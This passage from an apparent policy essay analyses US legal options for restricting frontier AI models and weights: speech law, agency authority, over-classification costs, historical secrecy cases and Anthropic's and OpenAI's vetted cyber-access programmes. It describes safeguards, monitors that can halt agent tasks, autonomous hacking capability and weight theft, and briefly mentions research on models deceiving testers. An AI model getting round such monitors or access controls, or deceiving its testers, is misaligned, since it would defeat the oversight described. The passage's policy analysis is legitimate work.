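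The government's reason for restricting weights may therefore matter more than whether weights are speech. A ban on publishing a model because it can break into networks by itself targets what the model does. If officials instead ban a model because it explains how to make nerve gas, they are objecting to information that people would read, and a court could well treat the ban as content-based. Unlike DeCSS, weights also have thousands of harmless uses, and a judge might decide that blocking all of them burdens more speech than necessary.

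#### Access to a running model

When the government cuts off access to a hosted model, customers can no longer get the model's answers, so the dispute is usually about whether those answers are speech and, if so, whose speech they are.

The law professor Eugene Volokh, as summarised by Mark and Scher, bases his argument on the rights of the audience, so it does not matter that a model is not a person. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, and people may read the works of dead authors, even though the propagandist and the author need not have rights of their own. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI outputs are not protected speech* that outputs have no protected speaker behind them. The Supreme Court gave corporations speech rights partly because they are associations of citizens, and a model is not an association of people.

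Mark and Scher take a position between the two. They think courts will protect text that a person produces with a model, because it amplifies that person's speech, but will not give the model itself rights. They reject the argument that a model's output is speech simply because people receive it, since the crash of a falling tree does not become speech when someone hears it.

The argument that the First Amendment protects a model's output works well for a user who asks for help with an essay. It works less well for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In Vartuli, the Second Circuit considered software that told customers when to trade currency futures. The sellers had told customers to obey it without thinking, and the court held that the software's instructions, used in this way, were not protected. Commands that an agent sends straight to another computer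 have an even weaker claim to protection, because no person reads them first.

### Why approval is easier to defend than classification

Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a classification scheme for AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint and would have to meet Stewart's test. They expect courts to treat rules requiring approval before a developer releases weights or offers access as "administrative" prior restraints, like the licensing of cinemas. Courts can uphold such restraints if the procedure is fair.

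The Supreme Court set out the procedure in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, courts must review a refusal quickly, and the government must justify the refusal. Judges disagree on whether the government must also start the court case. Mark and Scher add that the law needs clear standards for approval.

The export rules in *Bernstein* had seriously inadequate procedural safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. The rules set no time limit for an internal appeal and ruled out judicial review. Commerce's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 was similarly defective because it gave no public standard for getting a licence. The FRONTIER Act would do better because it gives its orders end dates and requires reasons, although its bar on most judicial review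 of provisional orders is a weakness. The AI Kill Switch Act allows a quick appeal but sets no end date for its orders.

If a court found an approval scheme content-based, the scheme would have to pass "strict scrutiny", meaning that it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher think it could. They rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. But the ban covered help given to particular groups, not publication to the world, so the case supports screening customers better than it supports a ban on open weights.

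Judges would probably also uphold an approval requirement for the less legal reason that delaying a model's release leaves everyone free to discuss it, whereas blocking a paper keeps an argument from the public.

Of the three approaches, born-classified status is the weakest under the First Amendment if it covers papers, because it silences everyone in a field without a finding about the individual paper. A statutory category is safer if it covers weights and security details but not research. Case-by-case orders let officials present evidence about a specific model, which helps them show that the harm is real. But these orders also give officials the most room to favour some developers over others, so they need the strictest procedures.

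### Who may act

Mark and Scher argue that no agency now has the power to classify AI research or require approval for models, and that Congress would have to grant it. Their main reason is the major questions doctrine. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court considered a rule that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. It held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" before it decides a matter of such economic and political importance. With private investment in AI above $100 billion in 2024, Mark and Scher have little doubt that licensing models would count as a major question.

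In Loper Bright (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency has held it consistently. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic departed from its earlier advice on remote access, which could make its reading less persuasive.

The government could argue that Congress has already authorized restrictions on frontier models, because the 2018 export law covers emerging technologies essential to national security. That argument seems fairly strong for restrictions on sending model weights abroad, but it is weaker for a rule about who inside the United States may chat with a model.

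Presidents have also used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden invoked in his 2023 order on AI. Mark and Scher consider the Act a poor basis for restricting releases, since Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before his successor revoked it, so the courts have not tested their view.

The major questions doctrine limits agencies rather than Congress, so it would not block a born-classified statute in which Congress itself defined the secret. If Congress instead created a statutory category for an agency to apply, it would have to name the subject clearly and give the agency an intelligible principle to follow. Case-by-case orders are safe under a statute written to authorize them, such as the FRONTIER Act, but vulnerable when an official relies on an older law written for another purpose.

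### How long the procedures take

An agency with clear authority still has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually requires it to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. Under an executive order, the White House budget office also reviews significant rules twice. Mark and Scher give these times:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Budget office reviews the proposed rule | Up to 90 |
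| Public comments | 30 to 60, or 180 for a complex rule |
| Budget office reviews the final rule | Up to 90 |
| Total if both reviews take the full time | 210 to 240, or 360 for a complex rule |

The 210-day total leaves out the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments. Even without that time, it is about seven months, which is as long as the longest estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

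The Paperwork Reduction Act adds another procedure when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say it can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days, apparently because their figure omits the budget office's final 60-day review. Some of this work can overlap with the rulemaking, but the agency may have to repeat the procedure whenever it changes what developers must report, which could happen often if tests keep changing.

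Agencies can skip public comment for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. Mark and Scher think AI rules might qualify. A rule about giving weights to foreign governments probably would, but the exception fits less well if most of the affected customers are American companies. Agencies can also skip comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. Courts say they read this exception narrowly, but a federal appeals court accepted it for 2003 rules that let officials revoke pilots' certificates on security grounds. Those rules came more than a year after the September 11 attacks. A trial judge later rejected the exception for the rule requiring masks on public transport during Covid-19.

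Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from public comment, budget office review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. This would save months, but public comments also help an agency find mistakes in its rules, such as a definition that accidentally covers a chemistry tutor. Congress could instead let a rule take effect at once, require the agency to take comments afterwards, and have the rule expire on a set date unless the agency confirms it.

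The delays mostly affect statutory categories. A born-classified law can take effect without an agency rule, although officials would soon have to write guides to what it covers. Officials can issue an order to a single company without public comment because it is not a general rule.

### Crimes that depend on an unclear definition

Due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids and for police and prosecutors to apply it consistently. Courts insist on more clarity if the law touches speech, since people who are unsure what is forbidden will keep quiet. Officials first told Bernstein, for example, that his paper, his code and his plain-English instructions all needed licences. They waited until June 1995, after he had sued, to concede that the paper did not need one. The Ninth Circuit also cited evidence that others in cryptography were censoring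 themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing officials.

A law that made "dangerous AI capabilities" born classified would have the same problem on a larger scale, because whether a result was secret might depend on a test nobody had run. Congress could limit punishment to people who knew the information was classified, but the law would then have little effect until an official told them, as with a case-by-case order.

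Secret definitions give developers less notice of what the law covers. The classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 can stand because crossing it is not a crime. If Congress made crossing it a crime, the government would have to notify each developer whose model was covered, which it could do without revealing the test. A published statutory category also gives fair notice if it uses a measure developers can check, such as training compute. Case-by-case orders give the best notice, if they state exactly what the company must stop doing.

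### Hearings and compensation

Due process also gives people a right to be heard before the government takes away something they are entitled to. In Bell v. Burson (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without a hearing on whether he might be at fault. Mark and Scher infer that a developer with an approved model could demand a hearing before losing the approval, but that a developer still planning one probably could not. They suggest licences that lapse unless renewed, so that no developer acquires a permanent right. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing later, as when it seizes spoiled food.

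A developer might also complain that officials had singled it out. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 2000 from a homeowner whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The developer would have to show that the difference in treatment had no rational basis, and Mark and Scher think such claims would rarely succeed. Anthropic's claim that other companies' models had the same weakness as Fable 5 is the kind of evidence a developer would need, but Commerce could answer by documenting why it thought Fable 5 was worse.

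The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher do not discuss this subject beyond warning that a developer's investment in a restricted model might entitle the developer to payment. No court appears to have decided such a case.

Under Penn Central v. New York City (1978), courts decide whether a regulation is a taking by considering how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. A four-month delay in releasing a model would probably not be a taking, because the developer would keep the weights, could use them internally and might still sell access to approved customers. The government would also argue that it was preventing harm rather than acquiring something for itself. A company that trains a frontier model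 in 2026 would struggle to claim that it did not expect regulation.

A developer has a stronger case if the restriction has no end date or officials take the weights for the government's own use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to protect. A developer that handed over its training methods under a promise of confidentiality could rely on that ruling if an agency leaked them to a rival.

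Born-classified status is the most likely to lead to a large compensation claim, because it could prevent a company from selling its model or even showing it to staff without clearances. Under a statutory category, developers would know the rules before they invested, which weakens any claim for models trained afterwards. A case-by-case order is more likely to surprise a company that has already spent the money, although the loss may be small if the order is short. The Invention Secrecy Act offers inventors compensation without making them prove a constitutional violation. Congress could do the same for AI, but the cost might be very high, since a few months' sales of one frontier model can be worth billions of dollars.

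## What over-classification costs, and what disclosure costs

Compensation would repay developers for what a restriction cost them, but the restriction would harm other people too. A hospital cannot repair a flaw it doesn't know about, and outside researchers cannot correct a test they aren't allowed to see. Such losses are among the effects of over-classification, which means keeping information secret when disclosure would do little or no harm, or for longer than disclosure would be harmful. Disclosure can also do harm, and with AI models some of that harm is permanent.

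### Why officials classify too much

Suppose an official must decide whether to release a report that a new model can break into a type of server common in hospitals. If she releases it and a criminal uses it, investigators will find her name on the decision and she will be penalized. If she keeps it secret and a criminal breaks into a hospital that would have repaired its servers had it known about the report, probably nobody will connect the break-in with her. She may therefore keep the report secret even if she believes that releasing it would prevent more attacks than it would cause.

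In 1997 the Moynihan Commission, which Congress had created to study government secrecy, described much the same problem. About 94% of classification decisions were derivative, meaning that staff applied someone else's earlier decision. An estimated three million people in government and industry could mark information as classified. Most had little or no formal training, and many agencies did not require them to put their names on their decisions. One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a family day because its signer worked under cover, although leaving out the name would have been enough. Some officials admitted classifying information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise.

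Officials can also gain from secrecy. The Moynihan Commission warned that some would welcome protection from outside scrutiny and keep more secret than the law allowed.

Congress tried to improve the incentives with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which let agencies reward employees for classifying accurately and for challenging bad decisions. The Act also required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to review how their agencies classified information. The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), published by their joint council, CIGIE, summarises the reviews of 13 agencies. No inspector general found in 2013 or 2016 that an agency had rewarded accurate classification, and none reported a penalty for classifying something wrongly. Employees can go to prison for leaking secrets but seem to risk very little by marking a harmless document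 Secret.

Officials classifying AI information would probably be even more cautious, because they would have little experience of which disclosures turn out to be harmless.

### How much is over-classified

Nobody knows how much information is over-classified. The Moynihan Commission collected estimates that ranged from 1% of classified documents to about 90% of classified information, and thought that trying to find a precise figure might be futile.

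GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) is the most useful check of actual documents. Auditors read 111 recently classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and questioned the classification of 29. In most cases, officials had treated similar information differently within one document, or the auditors doubted that all the information met the criteria for classification. The sample was not random, so the result can't be generalized to the whole Pentagon.

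ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives the latest inspection figures. Inspectors at five agencies checked 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common error was a missing list of sources, and a document with that error may still deserve to be secret, so the 34% does not measure over-classification. In GAO's sample, 84% of the documents had a marking error, but the auditors questioned the classification of only 26%.

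| Source of the figure | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | Roughly 90% of classified information would not qualify under a new system they proposed | Judgement, using a stricter rule |
| ISOO, for over a decade before 1997 | 1% to 10% of classified documents were unnecessarily classified | Agency estimate |
| Rodney McDaniel, former executive secretary of the National Security Council, cited in 1997 | Only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets | Impression |
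| A senior Pentagon security official, 2004 | 50% may be over-classified, including information classified at too high a level | Impression |
| GAO, 2006 | Questionable classification in 26% of 111 documents | Measured, but not a random sample |
| ISOO, fiscal year 2024 | Errors or discrepancies in 34% of 161 documents | Measured, but mostly errors in marking |

The two highest figures come from people who wanted a different system or were speaking from experience. They may be right, but they are not measurements.

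The reviews under the 2010 Act give even less idea of how often over-classification occurs. Five of the 13 inspectors general found instances of it in 2013, and three did in 2016. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* argues that over-classification has no generally accepted definition, and that the Pentagon's inspector general therefore mostly checked whether staff had followed procedure. A document can pass such a check even if it didn't need to be classified.

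The Justice Department's inspector general did not find widespread misclassification in 2013, but Courthouse News described some odd cases. In one, an FBI official had classified a terrorist watch list that was supposed to be public. He was following the practice of another intelligence agency where he had worked. The inspector general's 2016 follow-up found that the department had improved. The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* quotes the Pentagon inspector general's finding that officials there had fully carried out two of 13 recommendations and partly carried out the other 11.

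Reducing the number of people who can classify information has not solved over-classification. Almost 60,000 officials had original classification authority in the early 1970s, but fewer than 5,400 did in 1995 and 1,661 in fiscal year 2024. Yet according to Price (2017), in *National Archives*, agencies reported 39,240 original decisions and about 55.2 million derivative ones in fiscal year 2016, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one. The counts are rough, and the Information Security Oversight Office later found that most of the "hundreds" of classified documents one agency had reported were replies to emails or forwarded copies.

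Vague classification guides can therefore lead to over-classification. If an AI guide listed "cyber test results" as Secret without further detail, staff would apply the label to failed tests, harmless results and results that developers had already published. Only one of the nine guides that ISOO examined in 2024 met all the requirements. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader.

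### What secrecy costs

The financial cost is the easiest to measure, though agencies don't measure it well. The Moynihan Commission combined government and industry estimates to get a total of more than $5.6 billion for 1995, excluding the Central Intelligence Agency. More recent figures vary too much to be useful. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether the spending or only the accounting had changed.

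These sums cover the expense of guarding secrets, but not the value of what people could have done with the information. In 1970, a Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz warned that classifying technical information could easily do "far more harm than good" by stifling critical discussion and review. This would be a serious risk for AI testing. If a developer's test is badly designed, a small group of cleared staff may repeat for years a mistake that an outsider might have noticed by reading the method.

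Secrecy can also keep information from people inside the government who need it. The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks concluded that over-classification interfered with timely sharing of information. It also thought secrecy had hurt public debate. Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* reports the commission's finding that policymakers had lacked public support for effective action against terrorism, and that opinion might have been different if people had known more. Nobody can prove that openness would have prevented the attacks, but an official who wants money to defend power stations against AI hacking will find it harder to persuade Congress and the public if the evidence is secret.

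Some of the commission's own records are still classified, including 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reports given to the president before the attacks. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) says that the commission had wanted them released.

Appeals are slow too. In August 2026 the panel that hears final appeals over declassification had more than 1,200 cases waiting, and ISOO reported that over half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. A researcher who appealed the classification of an AI test result could easily wait until open-weight models had caught up with the tested model, and winning would then make very little difference.

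Tom Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents, told Congress that most of the Moynihan Commission's recommendations had never been carried out. In *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, Blanton (2016) repeated the commission's main recommendation, that Congress write a law to govern classification. An AI secrecy law could follow this advice on a small scale by including limits on officials from the start.

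### George Davida and public cryptography

The government has tried before to restrict academic research in computer security. In 1977 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a device for encrypting data. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. The same spring, a group of inventors in Seattle received an order on a voice scrambler, which the government did not withdraw until autumn.

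The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept. He argued that published work on codes could help foreign governments protect their messages and attack American ones. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in papers, others refused, and the field kept growing.

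The order on Davida delayed disclosure of his device by about two months, which probably mattered little to anyone but him. Other discoveries from the period are better evidence of the harm longer secrecy can do. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical method of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it. The secrecy therefore kept the idea from the public for only about four years. The method later helped to protect online shopping, banking and email.

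While designing an American encryption standard in 1974, IBM researchers found a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the technique around 1990. The NSA may have gained a great deal from those 16 or so years, since foreign designers did not know how to defend against the attack. But civilian designers did not know either, and FEAL, a cipher published by a Japanese company in 1987, turned out to be very vulnerable to it.

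Inman's fear was reasonable, because good public encryption did make some spying harder. But it also protected ordinary people and companies, and an agency whose job included breaking codes had little reason to consider that benefit. The two discoveries suggest that officials have trouble predicting how long a secret will last. An official in 1974 had no obvious way of knowing that outsiders would take three years to find public-key encryption but about 16 to find the attack on ciphers.

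### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year two teams altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams had American government funding.

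In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government advisory panel, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of two studies that had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. The panel could not compel the journals, but they held the papers while officials considered how to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

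The panel reversed its advice at the end of March 2012, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the risks more clearly, including the fact that ferrets infected with Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it. Public health officials had also argued that countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for, and nobody had found a workable way to share the details with only the right people. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

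The dispute therefore delayed publication by at most four to six months from the panel's first recommendation, and ordinary editing would have taken some of that time anyway. The pause in experiments probably set researchers back more. After publication, scientists could compare viruses from birds and patients with the mutations in the papers. A study in the same issue of *Science* as Fouchier's paper reported that some viruses in nature already had some of these mutations. It is uncertain how much such comparisons helped, because the same mutation can have a different effect in another strain.

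No one is publicly known to have used the papers to make a weapon. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, since few groups could do the work and a failed attempt might never become public. The six members who voted against Fouchier's paper may have judged the risk correctly even if no one has misused it.

Both disputes took place largely in public, and the people affected could argue with the officials. If the research had been born classified, Davida's university might not have known enough to protest, and health officials in other countries might never have learned about the mutations.

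### What disclosure costs

The case for secrecy is strongest when disclosure is hard to undo. The Moynihan Commission, though critical of government secrecy, accepted that it had protected Allied codebreaking in the Second World War and the lives of intelligence sources. Once a spy such as Aldrich Ames, a Central Intelligence Agency officer who worked for Moscow, has named a source, the agency cannot make that source's identity secret again.

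Published weights are similar, since nobody can recall them. A developer that holds back its weights can still publish them later.

Disclosure may also help attackers before it helps defenders, because an attacker can use one working method against every computer whose owner has not yet fixed the flaw. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had apparently stolen from the NSA. One exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. Many owners had not installed the patch, and in May attackers used the tool in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

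WannaCry also shows how secrecy can do harm. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for years without telling Microsoft, so nobody could repair it and the public remained vulnerable. When the thieves took the tool, the public suffered the harm of disclosure as well.

A thief who took a model's weights could do similar damage. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five security levels for protecting models, developed by researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation. The highest is meant to stop state spy agencies that can devote a thousand or more people to hacking, recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware. The lead researcher, Sella Nevo, says nobody yet has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet.

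Strong security would slow research. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and background checks can take months or years. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University, expected leading engineers to join a start-up rather than move to a remote secure site. Nevo's response to such concerns was that only the small groups working directly with the weights would need the strictest protection. That is a good reason to guard weights much more heavily than papers and test results.

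### A rule for deciding

The Moynihan Commission wanted officials to consider the costs of secrecy as well as the damage from disclosure. It built on a 1995 recommendation by the National Research Council that the benefits of classification should clearly outweigh the costs. For AI, the comparison depends heavily on time.

A simple rule is to restrict a capability if the harm avoided before others rediscover it exceeds the value of the defence and research lost. The calculation needs four quantities:

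- T is the delay, meaning the number of months between the start of the restriction and the point when others have the capability anyway.
- h is the extra harm that release would cause in an average month.
- b is the value of the defensive work and research lost in each month of restriction.
- F is the loss that occurs once, however short the restriction is. It includes the cost of secure computers and the value of projects that researchers abandon and never resume.

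Officials should restrict if

h × T > F + b × T.

If h is larger than b, this means that T must be longer than F ÷ (h − b). Otherwise, the restriction never does more good than harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that release would create a 3% chance each month of an attack costing $1 billion, so h is $30 million. If b is $10 million and F is $60 million, the break-even delay is 60 ÷ (30 − 10) = 3 months.

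| Delay before others catch up | Harm avoided | Defence and research lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | $210 million | $130 million | Restrict |
| 4 months | $120 million | $100 million | Restrict |
| 3 months | $90 million | $90 million | Equal |
| 2 months | $60 million | $80 million | Release |

Open-weight models trailed the best models by about four to seven months on cyber tasks in mid-2026, so with these invented numbers a restriction would be worthwhile if it began immediately. If others needed four months to catch up but officials took two months to act after the model's release, the restriction would be useful for only two months and would no longer be worthwhile.

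The break-even delay depends heavily on the monthly chance of an attack, which is the number officials know least about. If the chance is 2% instead of 3%, the break-even delay doubles to six months. If it is 1%, h equals b and no delay is long enough to break even.

Theft can also change whether a restriction is worthwhile. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of getting the weights at the start of each month and then shares them widely. A four-month restriction would protect the public for only about 3.1 months on average, avoiding about $93 million of harm at a cost of $100 million. A seven-month restriction would still be narrowly worthwhile, avoiding about $141 million of harm at a cost of $130 million. Wide sharing is a pessimistic assumption, because a foreign government that stole the weights might keep them to itself.

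#### Testing before deciding

Because published weights cannot be recalled, a brief delay can make sense even when a full restriction would not. Suppose officials in the two-month case don't know whether the model is dangerous. Release has a 20% chance of causing $150 million of harm a month and an 80% chance of causing none, so the expected harm is still $30 million a month.

Releasing the model immediately would cost $60 million on average, and restricting it for both months would cost $80 million. The developer could instead hold it back for one month of testing, which would cost $10 million in lost defence and research. The developer would then release the model if it proved harmless. Otherwise, officials would restrict it for the second month at a cost of $70 million. The average cost would be $10 million + 0.2 × $70 million = $24 million.

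This example assumes that the test is always right and that a short hold requires none of the one-off spending. It still suggests that a short review before release can be worthwhile even when months of secrecy would not be.

#### Using the delay to help defenders

The rule so far includes only the benefit of postponing harm. A restriction can also prevent harm if defenders repair their systems before others catch up. In the two-month case, if repairs made during the restriction prevented another $40 million of later harm, the total benefit would be $100 million, more than the $80 million cost, and officials should impose the restriction after all.

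Defenders can make these repairs only if somebody tells them what to repair or lets them use the model. Complete secrecy therefore gives up one of the main benefits of delay. A limited release to defenders preserves some of this defensive work, although each extra user increases the risk of a leak.

#### Who does the estimating

No official could estimate these numbers precisely, and some people will object to measuring deaths and damaged computers on the same scale. The harm is also uneven over time, and attackers may do most of it in the first weeks. The rule is still useful because it makes officials state how long they expect the secret to last and what others will lose in the meantime.

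With born-classified status, Congress would skip that step and decide for a whole class of capabilities before anyone knew how dangerous they were or how soon others would match them. An agency could apply the rule to each statutory category, but it would have to update its estimates often. Case-by-case orders fit the rule best, because an official can estimate the delay for one model and revise that estimate when a rival appears.

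Someone other than the official who makes the estimate should also check it. Suppose she counts the full $30 million of monthly harm, for which people might blame her, but only a tenth of the losses that fall on others. Her break-even delay drops from three months to about six days, so she would restrict almost everything. A statute could reduce this bias by requiring a written estimate of the delay and the losses, and by giving a representative of defenders and researchers the right to challenge it.

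## Who may use or study a restricted model

Researchers could challenge an official's estimate of a model's danger only if they could examine the model. In 2026, developers mostly decided who could do so. Anthropic and OpenAI ran trusted-access programmes that let vetted people and organisations use a restricted model or a version with fewer safeguards. The companies designed these programmes for people who defend computer systems, and the programmes are much less suited to people who want to study the models.

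### Anthropic's programmes

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials, only to members of a group it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

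Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that program members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria and had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The count is Anthropic's own, and the flaws remain dangerous until someone fixes them.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which followed on 9 June, are the same model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems are meant to detect when a Fable customer asks about hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be copying the model's abilities, and pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells the customer when this happens, and said at launch that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use the model with the cyber safeguards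 but without the biology and chemistry ones. A developer can therefore give a group access to one capability but not the others, which would be difficult if the law made the whole model secret.

Access widened over the following months, though not steadily. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have the model scan their own code for flaws. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, the technology site tbreak reported that only a set of American organisations could use it at first. In October Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers:

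- Defense Access is for work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access is for breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people. The target is two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets itself no deadline.

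Within six months, Anthropic went from giving access to a group it chose itself to running a programme that self-employed bug hunters could apply to join. By late November, its *Claude Mythos 5.2* also invited biologists to apply through a separate verification programme.

### OpenAI's programme

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked individuals' identities automatically. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two new tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as responding to attacks and checking fixes, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments.

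Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model with this rating, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers, which Fortune (2026) described as a handful of partners. The company said access through Daybreak Blue would follow.

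As of the end of November, according to OpenAI, a Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if her organisation also has approval for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although some may have it as an exception. An independent researcher therefore cannot get Astra's advanced functions by applying. She also cannot reproduce the cyber results that OpenAI published in September, because the company measured them with Blue access rather than the default safeguards.

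| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Individuals for Blue, organisations for Blue and Red |
| Vetting | Photo ID or business registration, and for Red Team Access proof of past work, background checks and secure devices | Identity, intended use, risk, and how much the applicant could help cybersecurity |
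| Monitoring | Anthropic stores prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and staff can review automated warnings | Automated systems check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task |
| What stays restricted | Extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent, among others; biology safeguards stay on | Work on systems without the owner's permission, and any use by the applicant's own customers |
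| After a refusal | The applicant may reapply after seven days | OpenAI's guide offers no appeal |

Neither company lets an outsider review its refusals. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* mentions appeals, for which staff may look at a person's ID records, but these appear to go to the company itself. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

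Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A security firm without access to Anthropic's Mythos has to compete with firms that have it, and it cannot demand from Anthropic the reasons and fair procedure that the law usually requires of a government agency. But AI companies can see how people use their models and can cut off a suspicious account at once. They also decide much faster than a government clearance office.

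### Who gets left out

The government also helped choose some early users. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) objected to the selection process, writing in August that roughly 100 organisations had access but nobody had published the criteria. She feared that researchers, small firms and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate for access.

Anthropic's October programme answers part of this criticism because its criteria are public. A small security-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can prove recent work. Universities may also apply. But the programme requires evidence from companies' own red teams, commercial testing firms and government red teams. A laboratory that studies how models deceive their testers belongs to none of these groups and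 does not mainly break into computers. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* named safety testers among the groups the company wanted to admit next, which is closer to what such a laboratory needs.

Access is less dependable for foreign researchers, who could lose a year's work because of a dispute that doesn't involve them. The June expansion of Glasswing covered organisations in more than 15 countries, but the Commerce Department's export letter cut off every foreign user ten days later. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations.

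"Open source" covers two groups that are treated very differently. People who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic promised $4 million in donations and later $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. Developers of open-weight models compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan reported that the government largely left these developers out when it previewed its framework.

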